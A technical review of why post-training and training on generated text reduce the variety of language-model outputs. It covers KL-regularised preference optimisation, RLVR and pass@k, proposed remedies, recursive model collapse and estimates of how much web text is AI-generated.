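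No one yet knows how a pattern this rare came to dominate. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, leaving harmless stories such as those about lighthouse keepers. The share of stories with one of the words rises by stage, from 3.0% in the SFT data to 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. For DPO, Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred responses, so the figures don't show whether these words were more common in preferred stories than in rejected ones, the difference that would teach a model to favour them.

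The 3.9% may also be the wrong comparison, because many post-training stories presumably answer detailed requests, such as one for a scene with a particular cartoon character. If the few responses to open requests like "write a story" often involve a lighthouse, a model could learn the pattern from them without amplifying it much. Counting the words only in responses to open requests would test this.

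Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, collected 44,782 stories from 20 models in four languages. When they banned the most common names, the models overused other names instead, and more of those names were invented. Turning on a model's reasoning mode left the names as concentrated as before, much as in the Olmo 3 experiment.

Keeping track of names across stories reduced the repetition of names. The model wrote each story with placeholders and suggested several sets of names, and a program then favoured sets with names the model had not overused. The chance that two randomly chosen characters share a name fell from 7.3% to 0.4%. The method changes only the names, so the stories could still repeat other elements, such as lighthouse keepers.

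### Default answers and answers on request

Models can still produce much of the missing variety when prompted for it, as the experiments with lists and reworded prompts showed, but strong enough training can remove that ability too. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) distinguish a model's default (how it answers when the prompt favours no perspective) from its steerability (how reliably it takes a perspective when told to). A model could have a narrow default and still be fully steerable.

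They used questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable options that reflect opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. For each of six pairs, they trained one copy of a model to favor each value. They then tested the copies on new questions, with and without an instruction to answer according to a given value. They applied SFT to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO to GPT-4.1 mini, and reinforcement learning from preference data to Llama 3.1.

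With SFT, the models' default shifted almost completely to the trained side early in the first pass through the data. Steerability started high and declined with training, until the models chose the trained side whichever side the prompt requested. DPO and reinforcement learning had similar effects, which were stronger when the training let the model move further from its starting point. Steerability lasted longer when the models answered in their own words. Some models that no longer picked the opposing option could still argue for it, but that ability also declined with more training.

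A model might fail to follow the instruction because it refuses or because it can no longer identify which option fits the requested view. Dierking and colleagues tested these explanations by asking the models only to identify the matching option. The models did worse on this task as steerability fell, and refusal explained only a small share of the failures.

After brief training on identifying the matching option, the Llama models' steerability rose from near zero to over 90%, while the default mostly stayed the same. The training questions and the steering prompts had similar wording, so part of the recovery may come from practice with that kind of prompt. Still, the quick recovery suggests that the models had kept some knowledge of the opposing view.

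The experiment shows that after further training, a prompt can fail to produce an alternative that it would have produced earlier. It doesn't show how steerable commercial models are, because it deliberately used one-sided training. Commercial developers train their models on many goals at once, often including following the user's instructions.

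## Why preference and reward training concentrate probability

A model trained with SFT reproduces the variety of its examples, whether broad or narrow. Preference optimisation and reinforcement learning can turn small differences in score into very large differences in probability. Much of this effect follows from the objective itself and would remain even with better optimisation.

### The optimum of regularised training

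In reinforcement learning from human preferences, developers first train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer. They then adjust the language model $\pi$ so that its answers $y$ earn a high reward $r(y)$, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Define a new distribution $\pi^*$, with a constant $Z$ that makes its probabilities sum to 1:

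$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Writing out the KL divergence and collecting terms then gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. DPO uses no separate reward model but has the same optimum.

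The odds between any two answers follow directly:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\;e^{(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta}$$

Suppose two answers are equally likely before training and their rewards differ by 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the higher-reward answer ends up $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely as the other. With $\beta = 0.01$, a reward difference of 0.1 has the same effect. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives 0.01 to 0.1 as the usual range of $\beta$ for preference training.

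Real training can stop well short of this optimum, and may not move directly towards it. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) examines how common programs implement the penalty. One popular algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. The usual way of coding its penalty gives a biased gradient, so the program does not optimise the intended objective.

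### Mode-seeking and mass-covering

A common explanation for the loss of variety is that reward training minimises the reverse KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, which mainly penalises a model for giving answers that the target rarely gives. Researchers call this direction mode-seeking because a model can do fairly well by covering one mode of the target and ignoring the rest. Pretraining and SFT minimise the forward direction, called mass-covering because it mainly penalises leaving out answers that the target gives.

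Suppose the target gives each of two good answers 49.9% of the time and a bad answer 0.2% of the time, and only two models are available.

| Model | First good answer | Second good answer | Bad answer | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 98% | 1% | 1% | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Broad | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.44 | 0.39 |

The narrow model scores better in the reverse direction, and the broad model scores better in the forward direction even though it gives the bad answer a third of the time.

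This contrast holds only when neither model can match the target exactly, because an exact match has zero divergence in both directions. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) make this point in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* and argue that it matters more whether the target itself is varied.

### When the target has a single mode

The optimal policy multiplies each answer's original probability by $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$, where $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty, and then normalizes. When rewards differ and $\beta$ is small, nearly all the probability goes to the highest-scoring answer. When rewards are equal, the answers keep their original odds for any $\beta$, so a good answer that was rare before training stays rare compared with the common ones.

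Between these cases, $\beta$ determines whether the answer with the higher reward or the one with the higher starting probability ends up more likely. In one of their simulations, two answers had rewards of 0.75 and 1, and the one with the lower reward started out about 6.7 times as likely as the other. The formula predicts that the more likely answer changes at $\beta \approx 0.13$, and in the simulation it changed between 0.15 and 0.10.

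Reversing the direction of the penalty, so that it becomes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, gives a different optimum:

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}$$

where $\Lambda$ is whatever number above the highest reward makes the probabilities sum to 1. For two equally likely answers with rewards of 1 and 0 and $\beta = 0.1$, this gives about 95% and 5%, or odds of 20 to 1 instead of 22,000 to 1. At $\beta = 0.001$ the odds reach about 2,000 to 1. A weak penalty can therefore produce a single mode in either direction, as GX-Chen and colleagues say, but the direction makes a large difference to how extreme the result is.

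Their correction changes the rewards. It picks an anchor $z$, the good answer that the starting model was most likely to give, and replaces the reward of every answer above a quality threshold with

$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The starting probability of $y$ now cancels in the formula for the optimum, so every good answer ends up equally likely. If one good answer started out nine times as likely as another and $\beta = 0.1$, the rarer one receives a bonus of $0.1 \times \ln 9 \approx 0.22$.

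GX-Chen and colleagues tested this on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that earned a reward of 1 for answering either "1" or "2". With ordinary rewards, all but one run settled on a single answer, usually the one the starting model favoured. With the correction, many runs gave both answers about equally often. The benefit was smaller on open-ended chat prompts. Models trained with two standard algorithms averaged 3.88 and 3.96 distinct kinds of answer, while those trained with two versions of the correction averaged 4.14 and 4.62, with standard errors of about 0.25. Diversity measured with embeddings did not improve and stayed below the starting model's.

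### Raters who prefer familiar text

The rewards themselves may favour common answers. Zhang and colleagues, who developed verbalized sampling, call this typicality bias. They point to psychological research showing that people tend to like what is familiar and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. They model the reward as the true quality of an answer plus a bonus for being likely under the starting model:

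$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

Substituting this into the optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\;e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

Among answers of equal quality, training then raises the starting probabilities to a power above 1, much as sampling at a low temperature does. If $\alpha/\beta = 4$, the power is 5, and a 60/40 split becomes $0.6^5$ to $0.4^5$, or about 88/12.

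Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, they tested whether the answer to which a base model assigned higher probability also tended to receive a higher helpfulness rating. It did, with an estimated $\alpha$ of 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using GLM 4.5.

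This is evidence of a bias, but its size is uncertain. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, and a base model may reasonably assign a higher probability to the clearer one. The estimates also use the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, so one cannot insert 0.57 into it directly.

Typicality bias also can't explain every repeated answer. It fits the finding that post-training amplified the base model's preference for the number 7. It fits less well with the stories about Elias and lighthouses, because their typical words were rare in the pretraining data. It would fit better if the base model already favoured those words when asked for a story.

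### Averaging raters who disagree

Even unbiased raters can produce a narrow model if training treats their disagreement as a difference in quality. Reward models usually assume that the share of people who prefer one answer to another depends on the difference in reward. If a share $p$ prefers the first answer, the fitted difference is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. For two answers that start out equally likely, the optimal odds are then

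$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If 80% of raters prefer one answer and $\beta = 0.1$, these odds are $4^{10}$, or about a million to one. Slocum and colleagues use this example to show that a view held by a fifth of the population can almost vanish from the output. Weak preferences are also amplified, so a 55/45 split between two synonyms becomes about 88/12 at $\beta = 0.1$ and about 500 million to one at $\beta = 0.01$.

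With three or more options, averaging can also favour a compromise that few people like best. Skobelev and colleagues cite a result that pooling raters with different criteria amounts to a Borda count, which ranks options by how often they win against the alternatives. Suppose 45% of raters rank three stories A, B, C, another 45% rank them C, B, A, and 10% rank them B, A, C. Story B wins 55% of its comparisons, A wins 50% and C wins 45%. B therefore earns the highest reward, although only 10% of raters rank it first.

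More data would not remove this effect or typicality bias, because both concern what the preferences are and how training combines them.

### Rewarding correct answers

In RLVR the reward is typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so raters' tastes and disagreements play no part. The optimum multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, $e^{1/\beta}$, before rescaling. Dymetman (2026) proves in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that as $\beta$ approaches 0, this optimum approaches the starting model with its wrong answers filtered out.

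Suppose a model gives five possible answers probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and only the first three are correct. Filtering out the incorrect answers raises the probabilities of the correct ones to 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, in the same proportions as before. In the ideal case, RLVR therefore reduces variety only by removing mistakes, but in practice it often narrows the range of correct answers as well.

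One reason is that some developers leave out the penalty. With $\beta = 0$, a model that always gives the same correct answer scores as well as one that gives all of them, and how training proceeds decides which of these results it reaches. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that it favours a single answer. In their simplified setting each answer $i$ has its own logit and probability $p_i$, and its advantage $a_i$ is its reward minus the current average. Following the gradient of the expected reward gives

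$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

Training multiplies each answer's advantage by the answer's probability, so common answers gain faster than equally good rare ones. Suppose a model gives one correct answer 40% of the time, another 20% and a wrong answer 40%. The odds between the two correct answers start at 2 to 1. The calculated odds rise to about 8 to 1 by the time the wrong answer has fallen to 1%, and to about 23 to 1 when it reaches 0.1%.

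With a KL penalty, the optimum keeps equally rewarded answers in the same ratio as in the starting model, and training in this simplified setting would converge to that optimum. Sinha and colleagues therefore go too far in calling this collapse inevitable even with the penalty. But the experiment with the answers "1" and "2" included a KL penalty and still mostly ended with one answer. The optimum alone doesn't explain that result unless the starting model almost never gave the other answer.

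Another reason, Dymetman suggests, is that a real model may be unable to match the filtered distribution exactly, so training has to select among imperfect options. In the example with five answers, one option is correct 93% of the time and otherwise keeps the right proportions. Another is correct 98% of the time but gives a single answer 88% of the time. The second option scores higher on the objective once $\beta$ falls below about 0.064, because the gain in accuracy then outweighs the penalty for being narrow.

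Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, also blame the reverse KL divergence and defend the target, while GX-Chen and colleagues blame the target. The two groups disagree partly about what counts as a varied target. Kruszewski and colleagues want to keep the starting model's proportions among correct answers, while GX-Chen and colleagues want every good answer to be likely, including those the starting model rarely gave.

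### What repeated attempts reveal

The main evidence about RLVR and variety comes from pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. If researchers generate $n$ answers and $c$ of them are correct, the standard estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The score for one attempt, pass@1, is ordinary accuracy. With many attempts, the score depends on how many problems the model can solve at all.

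If a base model solves each problem in 10% of attempts, and a trained model always solves 70% of the problems and never solves the rest, then on a single attempt (pass@1) the trained model scores 70% and the base model 10%. But the base model overtakes the trained model at 12 attempts per problem, and by 32 attempts it solves about 97% of the problems.

Researchers have found crossings like this in real models. Yue and colleagues (2025) reported that base models, given enough attempts, could already solve the problems that RLVR models solved. This challenged the view that RLVR discovers new solutions. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes falling pass@k alongside rising pass@1 as a frequent result of RLVR.

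Kruszewski and colleagues tested this on formal proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step, so a model is much less likely to get credit for a lucky guess than on questions with a short numerical answer. They trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek prover on about 10,000 problems and tested it on 200 others, with 256 attempts at each. Their GRPO model, trained without a KL penalty, was much more accurate than the starting model on the first attempt, but the starting model solved more problems when each had 16 attempts. After training, many problems of medium difficulty became easy, but the model could no longer solve some hard ones within 256 attempts. With a strong KL penalty, GRPO made fewer problems easy, but only three became unsolvable.

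Each model also wrote 16 solutions to a single problem. The starting model already assigned a high probability to all the trained models' solutions, and the GRPO model wrote the same solution 16 times. This supports the idea that RLVR mostly selects from what a model can already do, at least in this experiment. It doesn't establish a limit on what longer training or larger models can discover. The starting model had already been through SFT, so the experiment doesn't show how RLVR affects a base model.

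### When narrowing is useful

The higher pass@1 is worth more than variety to someone who asks a maths question once. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that the reverse direction of the penalty worked better than the forward direction on maths with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. It suggests this is because the forward direction keeps the output more random than is useful for mathematical reasoning. In the Lean experiment, models that drew on a wider range of known theorems tended to have higher pass@256 but lower pass@1.

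Variety helps when a program can check many attempts and keep a correct one. Slocum and colleagues imagine a geometry problem that can be solved only with coordinates, given to a model whose training favoured another method in 60% of cases. A model that almost always uses the favoured method could fail on every attempt, while a more varied one would eventually try coordinates.

Whether preference training should favour the majority depends on why people disagree. In the dataset that Slocum and colleagues used for training, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and other researchers attribute much of that disagreement to random error. Favouring the majority corrects such errors, but it removes views that people really hold if the disagreement reflects different tastes or values.

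### Training remedies and their costs

Slocum and colleagues change the penalty. The usual one combines two terms, since $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ equals the cross-entropy $H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ minus the entropy $H(\pi)$. The first keeps answers plausible to the starting model and the second keeps them varied. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives the entropy its own weight $\lambda$:

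$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] + \lambda H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\lambda}\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}$$

Setting $\lambda = \beta$ gives the ordinary optimum. When $\lambda = 1$ and the starting model gives both options equal probability, an 80/20 split among raters produces an 80/20 split in the output. In the same example, doubling $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.2 reduces the odds from about a million to one to about a thousand to one. Raising $\lambda$ is similar to raising the temperature over whole texts, so it preserves the ranking of texts by probability, which ordinary temperature can change.

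They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with this method and with DPO. The DPO model kept using the same name in stories about doctors, and raising the temperature to 1.4 made it produce strings that were not words. The new method produced similarly varied stories with much less damage to the text. But quality still fell when $\lambda$ was high, and a setting between the ordinary one and full proportionality worked best.

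Other remedies change how reinforcement learning treats correct answers. Sinha and colleagues divide each answer's reward by how often that answer appears in its group, which cancels the advantage of being common. On three sets of puzzles with many valid solutions, the model found 44%, 90% and 61% of the solutions with this method, compared with 16%, 32% and 10% with ordinary GRPO. The method needs a way to decide whether two answers are the same, which is easy for puzzles and difficult for stories. It also depends on group size, and with four answers per group the gain on the first set nearly disappeared.

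Kruszewski and colleagues train explicitly toward the filtered model, using a family of divergences that runs from forward to reverse KL. Settings closer to forward KL gave the highest pass@256 of any method they tested, but a lower pass@1 than GRPO. These settings were also unstable unless the researchers capped the training signal. The evidence comes mainly from one model and one task. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) approximates forward KL within each group of sampled answers because the exact version is intractable, so an answer that never appears in a group can't benefit directly.

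*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, published in May 2026, addresses the loss in SFT, before any reward is involved. Its method has three steps:

1. In pretraining, each document follows a short annotation that lists features such as its topic, field and characters.
2. In SFT, the model learns to write a response that fits an annotation, but training ignores errors in predicting the annotation itself.
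3. When someone uses the model, it first writes an annotation and then a response to match.

The model therefore learns how to respond from the SFT data, while its choice of what to write about still comes largely from pretraining. For stories, *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* reports that a 2.5-billion-parameter model trained this way closed about 85% of the gap in variety between an ordinary SFT model and the base model. The main drawback is that developers must annotate the pretraining data and train on it, so they can't simply apply the method to an existing model.

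The same study found that ordinary SFT on more examples made models less varied, whereas Skobelev and colleagues found that more examples brought their models closer to human variety. In both cases, the models' variety moved toward that of their training data. The Skobelev examples came from large human populations, while instruction data tends to cover a narrower range.

The remedies suggest that the loss of variety has several causes. Soft Preference Learning and DPO used the same preference data, so the objective must affect how much variety survives. The annotation method shows that much of the loss in SFT comes from learning which subjects to write about, and no reward formula can explain that part. The role of typicality bias is less clear, because a higher entropy weight would make output more varied regardless of what had narrowed it. A direct test would be to train copies of a model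 on preference pairs with and without a link between familiarity and approval, then compare how varied their answers are.

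## Training on generated text

Many models learn partly from text written by other models, which developers either generated on purpose or collected from the web. This can reduce variety in two ways. Each round of training and sampling loses some rare cases by chance, and a model trained on text that already lacks variety learns to write with the same lack of variety. Keeping human text in the training data largely solves the first problem but only limits the second.

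### Fit, sample, refit

Model collapse is the degradation of models trained repeatedly on model-generated data. In the simplest version, a developer trains a model on human texts, uses it to generate a dataset of the same size, trains a second model on only the generated texts, and repeats the process with each new model.

Suppose 1% of people compare time to a glacier, and the first model reproduces that share exactly. A sample of 100 of its answers will leave out this comparison with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. If the next model is trained on that sample and gives only answers it has seen, the comparison is lost permanently. As this repeats with a fixed sample size, rare answers tend to disappear first, and eventually only one answer remains. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, point out that an answer's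 chance of being the last one left equals its original share.

The same thing happens with continuous quantities. Suppose the data follow a Gaussian (normal) distribution, and each generation estimates the mean and variance from $n$ fresh samples by maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the samples most probable. The estimated variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. Samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the estimate is too low by a factor of $(n-1)/n$ on average. After $t$ generations,

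$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_t^2] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^{t} \sigma_0^2$$

With $n = 100$, the expected variance falls by 1% per generation, to about 37% of its original value after 100 generations.

Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ removes this bias and keeps the expected variance constant. But Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance goes to zero with probability 1. The same thing happens to a quantity that each generation multiplies by 1.5 or 0.5, with equal chances. The average factor is 1, but one rise and one fall leave 0.75 of the original. Most runs shrink, while a few grow enough to keep the average constant.

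For the same reason, a typical run of the maximum-likelihood example keeps about 13% of its variance after 100 generations, compared with an average of 37%. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that single runs matter more than averages because developers train only one sequence of models.

In a typical run with several dimensions, the effective rank also falls. By chance, the variance shrinks slightly faster along some directions than others, and these differences compound, so the cloud of points becomes more elongated as it shrinks.

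### The 2024 demonstration

Shumailov and colleagues showed the effect in a language model. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles, then used it to generate the next 64 tokens after each block of 64. These continuations became the training data for the next generation. Perplexity on real text (the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better) rose from 20 to 28 when later generations trained on none of the original data. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, the degradation was minor.

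Later generations of models produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability. They also produced some text that the first model would almost never have generated, so errors accumulated as the output narrowed.

Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated degradation, but their experiment did not isolate the effect of sampling error. They generated the text with beam search, which favours bland text, so the generator's output was narrow from the start.

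Researchers also disagree about what counts as collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions across 28 papers, including growing error, vanishing variance, the loss of rare cases and the appearance of invented ones. In one graph, an image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. One group of researchers called this collapse, while another considered it evidence that collapse had been avoided.

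### Replacing or accumulating data

Old web pages mostly stay online, so experiments that discard all earlier data are a poor model of the web. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared replacing the earlier data with each generation's output and adding the output to it. They trained models with 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The loss on test stories rose over the generations when they replaced the data, but stayed level or fell when they added to it. The amount of data alone doesn't explain this difference, because models trained on equally large datasets of purely generated text still got worse, though more slowly.

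Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, found the same contrast in three other settings. For one-dimensional Gaussian data with $n$ samples added per generation, they proved that the expected variance approaches

$$\sigma_0^2 \cdot \frac{\sin(\pi/\sqrt{n})}{\pi/\sqrt{n}}$$

The remaining variance is 98.4% of the original for $n = 100$ and 84% for $n = 10$. The loss stays small because the batch in generation $t$ makes up only $1/t$ of the pool. Its squared error is therefore weighted by $1/t^2$, and the sum $1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + \dots$ stays below 1.65. If each batch replaced the earlier data instead, every generation's error would count in full.

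A model can lose variety even when its error stays bounded. In an experiment with pictures of faces, Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that models trained on accumulated data still varied in major features such as gender, but no longer seemed to produce details such as glasses. Their language experiment also started from generated text, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories in TinyStories. Human writing may contain more rare cases that could be lost in training.

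Training on a pool that keeps growing takes more and more compute, so Kazdan and colleagues also tried drawing a fixed-size sample from the pool each time. These models did worse than models trained on the whole pool, but their error usually levelled off. In a separate test with Gemma 2 2B, adding generated examples to human ones helped only when there were about 1,024 human examples or fewer.

Other theoretical results are less favorable. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds that error keeps growing in a simple linear model when each round of training includes little real data. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes the proof of a related effect, in which as little as 0.1% generated data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This effect does not contradict the results on accumulation, because a model can stop improving without getting steadily worse.

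*Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, November 2026) analyses a more realistic case, in which each round adds a mixture of fresh real data and generated data to the pool, and the training does not distinguish between them. For Gaussian data, any fixed share of fresh real data, however small, is enough for the estimates to eventually approach the true values. The share can even shrink toward zero if it does so slowly enough.

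The error can take a very long time to shrink, however, because progress slows when more than half of each batch is generated. When 90% is generated, the squared error of the estimated mean falls in proportion to the number of rounds raised to the power −0.2, so reducing it tenfold takes about 100,000 times as many rounds.

Without fresh data, the estimates never converge to the true values, which Turgeman and Tirer count as collapse. They also prove that the expected variance never falls below $1 - 2/n$ of the original, where $n$ is the number of samples in the first batch. With 100 samples, that is 98%. Kazdan and colleagues say that much the same outcome avoids collapse, so much of the remaining dispute is about definitions and about which assumptions resemble real training. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that even accumulating data prevents collapse only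 under certain technical conditions.

### A generator that is already narrow

The Gaussian calculations so far assume that each model samples from exactly the distribution it learned. Deployed assistants don't, because post-training and sampling settings concentrate their output on the most likely answers.

Suppose a generator's output always has half the variance of its training data, with the same centre. Replacing the data then halves the variance in one step, no matter how many samples the developer draws. With accumulation, if the pool has variance $v_t$ after $t$ equal batches, adding the next one gives

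$$v_{t+1} = \frac{t\,v_t + \tfrac{1}{2}v_t}{t+1} = v_t\left(1 - \frac{1}{2(t+1)}\right)$$

The variance now falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{t}$ and never levels off. The table compares the two effects by the share of the original variance left after 100 generations. The narrow generator draws unlimited samples, so its column includes no sampling error.

| Training data | Faithful generator, 100 samples per generation | Generator that halves the variance |
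|---|---|---|
| Generated data replace the old | 37% | Almost none |
| Generated data join the old | 98% | 11% |
| The same, but half of each new batch is human | Over 99% | 68% |

Accumulating data nearly eliminates the loss of variance from sampling error but only slows the loss from a narrow generator. Adding fresh human data stops that loss too, but the variance settles at about two-thirds of the human level.

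The final Olmo 3 assistants kept only about a third of the base model's variety in answers to a single prompt, so halving the variance is not extreme for that case. But generated text on the web answers many prompts, and the people who write them add variety. Since the essays pooled from many questions were narrow mainly in style, a model trained on such text would probably become narrower in style more than in subject matter.

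### Choosing which samples to keep

Developers usually filter generated data before training on it. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied filters that accept or reject each sample using outside knowledge, such as the judgement of a person or a stronger model. They trained an image model on 500 handwritten digits and then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own output. With filtering, its digits ended up looking about as good as those of a model trained on 60,000 real images, but they degraded severely and lost their variety when the output wasn't filtered.

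The filter helps because it adds information that the small original sample lacked, but in the long run the model converges on what the filter treats as correct. Yi and colleagues prove this convergence for linear regression, and their theory predicts that the early gains will level off or reverse unless the filter is unbiased. Filtering can therefore correct sampling error, but how varied the output remains depends on how much variety the filter accepts.

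A narrow filter can undo the protection that accumulation provides. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) analysed a filter that keeps the samples closest to a fixed target. They proved that, under their assumptions, the variance of Gaussian data goes to zero even when all the old data stay in the pool. The variance falls as a power law because each selected batch is narrower than the pool it came from. The narrow generator above follows a power law for a similar reason.

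The experiments with image models gave more mixed results. The filters used a small, unrepresentative set of real images as a reference. The measure of variety was recall, the share of the range of real images that the generated ones cover. On CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles, three standard filters gave a recall of 0.35 to 0.47 after ten rounds, against 0.48 for random choice. But on pictures of faces, the same filters gave 0.46 to 0.51, against 0.28 for random choice. Combining references from ten sources did better than random choice on all three datasets, with a recall of 0.57 to 0.71. Even a biased filter can therefore preserve more variety than no filter if it removes enough bad samples, but a broader reference is safer.

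Filtering by popularity has the same risk as preference training. Yi and colleagues cite earlier work showing that repeatedly training on the outputs people prefer pushes a model toward the highest-scoring outputs and eliminates the rest.

### Several models and varied prompts

Using several generators can help if they make different mistakes or favour different answers. The Olmo 3 comparison couldn't isolate the effect of having only two teachers. Hodel and West (2025) tested the effect of the number of models more directly in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*. They split a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model, pooled everything the copies wrote, and divided it among them again for the next round.

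A single model had the lowest perplexity on real text at first, because it had the most data to learn from. Over ten rounds, using four models gave the best average result, and the best number of models grew with the number of rounds. Having several models still helped when real text replaced 10% of the generated data in each round.

Part of this advantage may come from slower training. Each of the 16 models sees only a sixteenth of the data per round, so it may drift less from its starting point. Also, perplexity measures how well a model predicts real text, not how varied its output is. Since commercial models often give similar answers, using several of them may add less variety than one would expect from their number.

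Varied prompts make the generated text more diverse before any model is trained on it. They can also keep sampling error from leaving out rare cases. A developer who requests metaphors about glaciers will get some every time, but this works only for cases the developer thinks to request.

*Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) varied how many school maths problems GPT-4.1 used as starting points for writing new ones. With fewer starting points, GPT-4.1 wrote more variations on each. The measured diversity of the resulting data correlated with the performance of a small Llama model trained on it. *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation* (2026) also found it critical to combine global diversity (roughly, the range of subjects) with local diversity (roughly, the variation within each subject).

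Varied prompts cannot add knowledge that the generator lacks. On a cybersecurity task in the same study, the student model's accuracy rose from 40% to 65%, close to its teacher's 70%, and stopped improving after about 128,000 examples. On school maths, more data kept helping the student, which reached at most 75% compared with the teacher's 88%. On a set of law questions that the teacher answered correctly only 57% of the time, the student improved with simple generated examples but not with complex ones.

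These methods suit a company that generates its own training data. *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that most remedies assume the developer controls the training loop, knows which model wrote the data or has labels for it. A developer who collects text from the web may have none of these.

### How much of the web is generated

Estimates of how much web text is AI-generated vary widely, partly because they count different pages. For *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026), Pew Research Center ran almost half a million English-language pages from the Common Crawl web archive through Open Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. About 10% of all pages in the July 2026 sample showed signs of AI authorship (The Next Web, 2026), but that sample includes pages published before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Among pages published since the launch, the share was 35% (Pew Research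 Center, 2026).

Dolezal and colleagues also estimated about 35% for websites newly published by mid-2025, using samples from the Internet Archive. This figure includes sites that AI wrote only in part, according to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) cites a higher estimate from the company Graphite, which classified nearly half of a sample of English-language pages from Common Crawl as mainly AI-generated.

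The agreement on 35% is weaker evidence than it seems, because both studies used detectors from the same company, Pangram. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* recommends treating detector scores as noisy measurements instead of labels. If a detector flags a share $f$ of pages, catches a share $b$ of the generated ones and wrongly flags a share $a$ of the human ones, the true share is

$$\frac{f - a}{b - a}$$

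Suppose a detector flags 10% of all pages and catches 90% of the generated ones. The true share of generated pages is then about 10% if the detector wrongly flags 1% of human pages, but only about 6% if it wrongly flags 5%. If the detector instead flags 35% of all pages, the same increase in false positives lowers the true share proportionally much less, from about 38% to 35%.

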